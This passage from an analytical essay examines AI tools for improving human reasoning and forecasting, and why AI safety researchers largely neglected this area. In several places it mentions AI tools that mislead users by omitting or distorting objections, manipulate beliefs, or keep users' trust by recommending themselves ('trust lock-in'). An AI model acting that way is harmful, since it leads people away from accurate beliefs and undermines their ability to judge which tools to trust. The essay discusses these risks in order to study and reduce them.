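Lewis leaves the truth ratings to people, which avoids the problem, described earlier, of users accepting a machine's verdict too readily. The AI could still mislead them by leaving out the strongest objection or rewording it badly, so a careful user has to check the map against the original. FLF gave the entry $5,000 and called it promising, although the judges were split on its minimal design. No one has measured whether HowTruthful's users reach more accurate conclusions.

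### When the tools become cheap to build

Forethought's later *AI for AI for Epistemics* considers what happens when AI does most of the research and programming. It argues that two years earlier the main obstacle had been the quality of language models, but that by the time of writing it was mostly a lack of people building tools with them. It also argues that as AI takes over development, anyone who can pay for enough computing power will be able to build powerful tools quickly, and that the remaining difficulties will be computing costs, getting people to trust the right tools, and knowing whether a tool's answers are good.

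The last of these raises the problem of scoring an adviser again. Automated researchers can try thousands of changes to a forecaster and keep the ones that improve its score. They can't do this for a tool that clarifies ideas unless someone can tell a real clarification from one that is merely satisfying. Human judges could help, but their share of the cost would grow as automation made the other work cheaper. Suppose a project costs 100, of which 10 pays for human judgement. If automation cuts the other 90 by 99%, the total falls to 10.9, and human judgement makes up 92% of it. Developers will then be tempted to replace the judges with AI, whose errors could carry over into the new tool.

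Forethought worries most about "epistemic misalignment", in which a powerful tool steers people away from the truth without anyone noticing, and "trust lock-in", in which people keep relying on a tool that doesn't deserve their trust because it recommends itself. Both could get worse if such tools become cheap to build. Building a good misinformation tracker currently takes editorial judgement and expertise, which Forethought thinks responsible organisations tend to have more of. They could lose that advantage if computing power replaces judgement and expertise, because propagandists have access to computing power too.

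The article recommends starting early on work that AI can't speed up much, such as collecting examples of wise human decisions. It also recommends making tools open to inspection, and suggests that small organisations with good motives could evaluate tools that larger ones build. Forethought acknowledges that getting tools adopted early may conflict with avoiding lock-in, but replies that some tool will benefit from being first anyway.

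That reply is reasonable for tools whose track record people can check. It is weaker for tools for clarifying ideas or judging arguments, because even an honest developer could unknowingly build one that is subtly misleading. For those tools, better evaluation should come before a campaign for adoption. The prediction about costs already looks sound, since hackathon teams in 2025 could produce a working demonstration from little more than a description of what they wanted.

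### Evidence of harm and the case for remedies

*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) is the strongest sign that this subject has reached mainstream AI research. Its thirty authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, and several researchers who study persuasion. The review describes three ways in which AI can damage a society's ability to form accurate beliefs. AI can persuade and manipulate people, whether or not anyone intends this. It can lead them to hand over so much thinking that their own abilities decline. And when people and AI systems learn from each other's output, the range of ideas available to both can shrink.

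They argue that these mechanisms strengthen one another. For instance, someone who has stopped checking claims is easier to manipulate. They also conclude that AI could be an unprecedented means of improving epistemics, but that "this will not happen by default".

How far this supports building tools depends on the mechanism. Evidence that AI can change people's beliefs suggests that a well-designed tool could correct false ones, since persuasion can correct beliefs as well as distort them. Separate trials are still needed to establish whether such tools work. If the problem is a decline in people's own abilities, another AI tool could add to it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports both effects from randomised trials and links them to a gradual loss of human influence.

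This objection applies especially to the agenda's adviser. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) warns that an AI which solves problems people haven't yet put into words could weaken their curiosity, the habit of noticing gaps in their own knowledge. If the adviser always supplied the missing question, officials could become worse at finding it themselves. Designers can reduce this risk by having the tool ask users for their reasons before it offers its own. *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (2026) describes a classroom AI designed on this principle, to prompt students' thinking about climate change without supplying conclusions.

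The third mechanism is a reason to be cautious about mediators. If thousands of groups used one model to draft their common positions, the statements might become more alike even though each group was satisfied with its own. Tests on single groups would not reveal this. Yang and colleagues also sensibly propose reforming institutions and incentives, since a fact-checker has little effect on a platform that earns money from outrage.

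### Bias, influence and adoption

Even a fair tool could fail because people think it is biased. A reader of Forethought's newsletter worried that half the public would see such tools as left-wing and the other half as right-wing. They proposed building a separate language model with fully public training data. Critics could then search the data for bias, but few users could inspect so much text, and the data alone wouldn't settle whether the model's answers were fair. Community Notes takes a more practical approach by requiring approval from opposing sides, though this doesn't protect against biases that both sides share.

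Influence over opinion could also become concentrated in a few companies. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) lists more uniform beliefs and the growing authority of model providers among its concerns. Many tools in this field run on a handful of commercial models, so a change to one model could shift the advice of dozens of apparently independent products. Finnveden suggests that institutions with different political loyalties each check AI systems or train their own, then see whether the results agree. Agreement would be reassuring only if the institutions had not all started from the same model. He also wants rival groups, such as governments and opposition parties, to get access to powerful tools at about the same time, so that none can use early access to stay ahead.

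For now, most of these tools have too few users to have much influence. According to Lewis, about 200 people joined the online forum for FLF's competition, and some stayed to keep improving their projects. Several projects from the 2025 fellowship have also continued, some with FLF's support, but the organisers were undecided about running another fellowship. Community Notes reached a large public because X places the notes directly under posts, where people see them without seeking them out. A minister would have to choose to consult an AI adviser, and those who most need one may not do so because they don't think they have missed anything.

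## Why did few safety researchers take it up?

Forecasting accuracy was easy to measure, but improving it looked like capabilities research. Helping officials decide well looked more like safety research, but it had no accepted measure and required access to people ML researchers seldom meet. Together, these obstacles fit the evidence better than any single cause. This explanation is still an inference, because nobody appears to have asked safety researchers why they chose other subjects.

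Two of the 2021 agenda's four authors kept working on forecasters. Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety released FiveThirtyNine in 2024, and Steinhardt co-wrote *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, which Finnveden's 2024 essay for Forethought listed as earlier work in the area. Few others joined them, and hardly anyone built the adviser.

### Seven neglected problems

In June 2022 Hendrycks and Mazeika rated twelve research problems from one to three on importance, neglectedness and tractability, the same factors as in the 2021 paper. They defined importance as how much substantial progress would reduce risk. They described the ratings as rough estimates that would change.

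Epistemics and six other problems received the top mark for neglectedness. The table compares them with interpretability, which is listed as "transparency" in the 2022 ratings. The last column comes from a separate count, in which a language model sorted 55,794 papers from three leading ML conferences between 2019 and 2026 and classed 2,328 as safety research.

| Problem | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability | Papers on the nearest topic |
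|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest AI (models that state only what they hold to be true) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 34 (scheming and deception) |
| Power aversion (models that avoid gaining needless power) | 3 | 3 | 2 | No matching topic |
| Moral decision-making (models that apply ethical theories) | 3 | 3 | 2 | No matching topic |
| Value clarification (AI that does moral philosophy) | 3 | 3 | 1 | No matching topic |
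| Cooperative AI (systems that cooperate with people and each other) | 3 | 3 | 1 | 45 (multi-agent safety) |
| Cyberdefence | 2 | 3 | 3 | No matching topic |
| Epistemics | 2 | 3 | 2 | 8 (strategy and forecasting) |
| Interpretability | 3 | 1 | 1 | 657 |

The topics match the problems only loosely. For example, the figure of 34 papers for honesty is too low because papers on truthfulness were counted separately. But most of the problems that looked neglected in 2022 still seem to get few papers, at least at conferences. Even cooperation accounts for only about 2% of the safety papers. So some of the reasons few researchers took up epistemics probably apply to the other problems too. A new subject has few supervisors, datasets or earlier papers to build on, whereas interpretability already had a large community in 2022.

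How neglected a problem looks also depends on which work one counts as part of it. The 2022 post by Hendrycks and his co-author gave cooperative AI the top mark for neglectedness, but a reader pointed out that Google Scholar had indexed nearly 10,000 papers from 2020 on multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several AI systems learn in a shared environment. Forecasting likewise looks much less neglected if one includes people who don't call their work safety research.

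### Three tests of the measurement explanation

One possible explanation is that epistemics gave researchers no property of a model to measure. ML researchers usually show progress by comparing models on a shared test, but work on epistemics aimed to improve the judgement of people such as ministers. This is an inference from how the field works, and nobody has documented researchers giving it as a reason.

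Forecasting is a counterexample, because accuracy is a property of a model. Researchers had the Autocast benchmark from mid-2022, and its best model was far behind the human crowd, which left plenty of room for improvement. Yet start-ups, forecasting organisations and hobbyists did most of the later work on forecasting.

Autocast may have come too early for the models of its time. If a task is well beyond current models, a researcher can spend a year gaining a few points and then lose the lead to the next general-purpose model. That would explain why ML researchers of every kind waited, but not why safety researchers remained a small minority of those working on forecasting once better models arrived.

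Cyberdefence also lies outside the model, but researchers can check the results. After an AI system repairs a program, they can test whether the program still works and whether the old attack still succeeds. Companies and governments also want such systems. From 2023 to 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built systems to find and repair flaws in widely used software.

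AI companies also had their own reason to support related research, since they need to know whether a new model can help hackers before they release it. Anthropic and the American and British government institutes used Cybench, a test of hacking skill, for this purpose, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*. Demand from inside the safety field helped Cybench succeed, though its success isn't evidence that defensive research grew. A hacking score could affect whether a company released its model, whereas a good score on a forecasting test was useful to traders and tournament entrants.

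Interpretability, by contrast, grew without agreed measures of success. The 2022 post gave it the lowest mark for tractability and noted that the area had missed its own goals, such as finding a function that another person had hidden in a model. The post also listed criticisms, which Hendrycks and his co-author did not necessarily share, including that interpretability had no metrics. Interpretability still overtook adversarial robustness in the conference count in 2023 and became the largest safety topic.

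The comparison with interpretability is not quite fair, because interpretability already had many researchers in 2022 and had received tens of millions of dollars from DARPA. Companies also wanted it, since doctors and other professional users are wary of systems that can't explain their decisions. But the comparison does show that a field can grow without a benchmark.

Researchers in interpretability and cyberdefence can also run most of their experiments on a computer. A student can download a model, examine its internals and publish the findings. But the student can't test whether an adviser improves a ministry's decisions unless the ministry takes part. The difficulty of measurement therefore explains fairly well why few researchers worked on advisers, but it doesn't explain well why few worked on forecasting.

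### How benchmarks direct effort

According to Hendrycks and Mazeika, a problem is more likely to be tractable if it has "measurable benchmarks" and researchers are making progress on them. This is a sensible rule for choosing projects, because rising scores are evidence that more work will bring more progress, and a benchmark gives newcomers a definite task.

The rule can also reinforce itself. Someone builds a benchmark for the part of a problem that is easiest to measure. Scores rise, the problem starts to look tractable, and students and funders choose it. The parts without a benchmark still look intractable, partly because few people have tried them.

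Accuracy is the easiest part of epistemics to measure. Suppose officials consult a forecasting system on 5% of the decisions where it could help, and it improves 30% of those. It then improves 1.5% of the decisions where it could help. If better accuracy raises the 30% to 40%, the total rises to 2%. If better training and design instead raise use from 5% to 15%, the total rises to 4.5%. A forecasting benchmark would show only the gain in accuracy.

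A founder who has sold forecasting platforms since 2006 thinks donors keep paying for accuracy, platforms and tournaments partly because such work is measurable and produces clear deliverables. The founder's two companies have worked with more than 150 companies, government agencies and think tanks. According to the founder, clients cancelled because too few employees took part or because managers ignored the results, never because the forecasts were inaccurate.

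The founder now sells forecasts as part of a broader analysis for managers, and so has a commercial interest in this diagnosis, but the former Treasury adviser said something similar about ministers' offices. Researchers could measure the use of forecasts directly, for example by recording whether officials read a forecast and then changed a plan. This would take months and need the officials' consent, while a benchmark can score a new model overnight.

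The Brier score, the usual measure of forecasting success, had another disadvantage for safety researchers. Because it tends to track general ability, the 2022 post by Hendrycks and his co-author advised "safety-minded researchers" not to use it as their main summary of calibration. Researchers who followed this advice had reason to distrust the measure forecasters use to judge success.

### Fear of advancing capabilities

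The concern about capabilities is well documented. Hendrycks and Mazeika introduced epistemics as "tentative" because of it, and did so for none of the other eleven problems. This warning may have put researchers off, but that is an inference.

Some people in the field still worry that improving an AI system's epistemics would also improve its capabilities. A reader of Forethought's later article on automated research objected that good research largely means judging what is known and what follows from it. Anything that improves an AI system's general judgement would therefore make it better at research, perhaps including research on more powerful AI. The reader doubted that every gain in epistemics brings an equal gain in capabilities, but had no solution to the problem.

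But safety researchers did not avoid this side effect elsewhere. Hendrycks and Mazeika gave a similar warning about training models on users' preferences, because users prefer smarter models. Much of alignment training relies on such preferences, yet it was the second-largest safety topic in the conference count, with 457 papers. If most researchers had followed the rule against capabilities externalities, alignment training should have drawn fewer papers too.

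The rule may have mattered more for epistemics because the benefit to safety was harder to see. Researchers can show directly that a model refuses dangerous requests, but to justify training a better forecaster they have to argue that an official will one day use it to avoid a mistake. When the benefit is that remote, even a modest risk of speeding up AI can seem a good reason to work on something else.

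### The authors' lukewarm endorsement

Hendrycks and Mazeika gave epistemics and cyberdefence only two marks for importance, while most of the other problems received three. The 2022 post described cooperative AI as the part of systemic safety most directly aimed at existential risk. A student who relied on the ratings could easily have found a problem that seemed more important than epistemics and equally neglected.

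The influence of the ratings is undocumented. The importance marks also don't predict well what researchers did afterwards. Power aversion and value clarification received the top mark but are too small to have their own topics in the conference count, while cyberdefence received a lower mark and attracted a major government competition. The tractability marks fit slightly better, since cyberdefence was the only problem with three. But interpretability grew despite having only one tractability mark, and in any case a rating may simply reflect what researchers already believe about a problem.

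### Progress from elsewhere

Safety researchers may have stayed away because they expected others to do the work. In the 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden advises against working on problems that computing power or industry will solve anyway, which reflects this expectation. The advice draws on the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that general methods using more computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise.

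The careers charity 80,000 Hours repeated the concern in September 2025. Its *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* accepts that companies may build many of these tools for profit, such as forecasting tools for financial trading. The argument is well documented for 2024 and 2025, but it can't explain the earlier neglect, because supporters of the 2021 agenda were already complaining in 2022 that hardly anyone cared about machine forecasting.

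Models were too weak for forecasting in 2022. By late 2024, Metaculus was already running tournaments for bots, and start-ups were building forecasters. A safety researcher therefore had perhaps two years, less time than a doctorate usually takes, to make an unusual contribution to forecasting accuracy.

Safety researchers have kept working on cyberdefence and interpretability despite commercial interest in both. In forecasting, commercial interest may have changed who did the work more than how much was done. Someone who wanted to build a forecasting system in 2025 could join a start-up without having to present the project as safety research.

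### The collapse of FTX

The failure of FTX in November 2022 left the prizes for the Autocast competition in doubt and probably discouraged some entrants. But Hendrycks and Mazeika had already rated epistemics as highly neglected that June, so the loss of FTX's money can't have caused the original neglect.

It also doesn't explain why epistemics still attracted few people as the field grew quickly. The conference count found 48 safety papers in 2022, 101 in 2023 and 370 in 2024. Another estimate suggests that the number of people doing technical work at AI safety organisations grew from about 300 in 2022 to 600 in 2025.

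Most of the growth came from researchers with no known ties to safety organisations or their funders. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such ties. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available full text did, or about 16%. The newcomers probably depended little on donors like FTX. They were also less likely to have read a proposal about advising heads of government, and more likely to pick a safety topic close to their earlier work on language models.

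### Skills, jobs and access

Hendrycks and Mazeika list several features that make a problem more likely to be neglected, including that it falls outside most researchers' skills, that its harms are spread widely, and that people don't consider it respectable or serious. They do not say which of these applies to epistemics. The 2022 post does say that a lack of skills holds back research on moral decision-making, because few ML researchers have taken a course in normative ethics.

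Epistemics probably has the same difficulty. To test an adviser properly, a team needs someone who can design experiments on human judgement, someone who understands how a ministry works, and officials willing to take part. According to the founder of the forecasting companies, a team may need former senior officials just to get a meeting with officials who have money to spend. Contracts then take months and are sometimes impossible to get.

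There are also few jobs in this area. 80,000 Hours warns that people who want to build decision-making tools may have to start their own projects. It says the work includes making demonstrations, designing interfaces, studying what users need and persuading people to use the tools. None of this is likely to get a paper into an ML conference, and a doctoral student who spent two years persuading a ministry to try a tool could have nothing to publish if the minister were replaced.

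Missing skills are a poor explanation for the lack of safety researchers in forecasting, since hobbyists with no special training have built some of the best forecasting bots. The explanation fits several of the comparison problems better. Cybersecurity was already a profession with its own employers and conferences, so an ML researcher could find colleagues who knew the subject. Moral decision-making and value clarification need help from philosophers and have remained small.

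### Doubt that forecasts change decisions

Some researchers may have thought that better forecasts would make no difference. The 2022 post included Taleb's warning about false security among its criticisms, so people had already raised doubts about forecasting by then. The complaint that forecasters can't point to better decisions became prominent only in the dispute of 2026, so it is weak evidence of what researchers thought in 2022. Many of them may never have considered the question.

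### The case that the neglect was right

Safety researchers were scarce in 2022, with perhaps 300 people doing technical work. Each one who moved to forecasting would have been a real loss to research on honesty or power aversion, which Hendrycks and Mazeika considered equally neglected and more important.

Later events support the decision to leave forecasting accuracy to others. By late 2026 the best AI forecasters were roughly as good as human experts, and safety researchers had played only a small part in that progress. If more of them had worked on it, AI forecasters might have reached that level some months earlier, but the work would have risked making models better at planning and research too.

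Donors had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, according to an estimate in *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, but few decisions had clearly improved as a result. If organisations devoted to forecasting struggled to show such improvements, a few ML researchers with no contacts in government would probably have done no better.

Even supporters of the work recommend it cautiously. 80,000 Hours expects some projects to achieve very little and some to do harm, for example by giving one group a dangerous advantage over others. It says the area is too immature to recommend as widely as more established ones.

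### The case that the neglect was a mistake

Building a good forecasting system doesn't guarantee that people will use it. 80,000 Hours gives the example of mRNA vaccines. The underlying technology had been shown to work by the mid-2000s, but vaccines against COVID-19 arrived only in late 2020, almost a year into the pandemic. A similar delay with AI tools could be harmful. If governments had a reliable way to verify each other's promises a few months earlier, they might agree on safety limits before anyone built a dangerous system.

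Waiting for general progress could also take too long, because very powerful AI may already exist by the time general models can advise a government well on how to handle it. Companies have much less reason to build tools for ethical reasoning, or for forecasts that nobody can trade on, so commercial progress would not fill these gaps.

*AI for epistemics the good the bad and the ugly* makes an argument like Finnveden's about self-reinforcing habits of reasoning, and concludes that near-term work is "unusually important". That conclusion depends on early habits being hard to change later, which is difficult to test in advance.

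The $100 million is weak evidence against such work, because much of the money went to human forecasting and hardly anyone funded a machine adviser or a careful trial of one. 80,000 Hours would like perhaps a few hundred more people to work on decision-making tools, which is a lot compared with the about 600 people who worked in technical safety in 2025. It acknowledges that Forethought's researchers want many more and that its own estimate may be too low.

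Those who criticize the neglect can show that an adviser is missing, but not that one would work. The defenders have the better case on accuracy, because forecasting systems were developed without much help from safety researchers. The critics are more convincing about the adviser and about getting officials to use forecasts, because companies and benchmarks were unlikely to fill those gaps. A few researchers could have run small trials with real officials without diverting much effort from the rest of the field, and a clear failure would have given donors a good reason to spend their money elsewhere.
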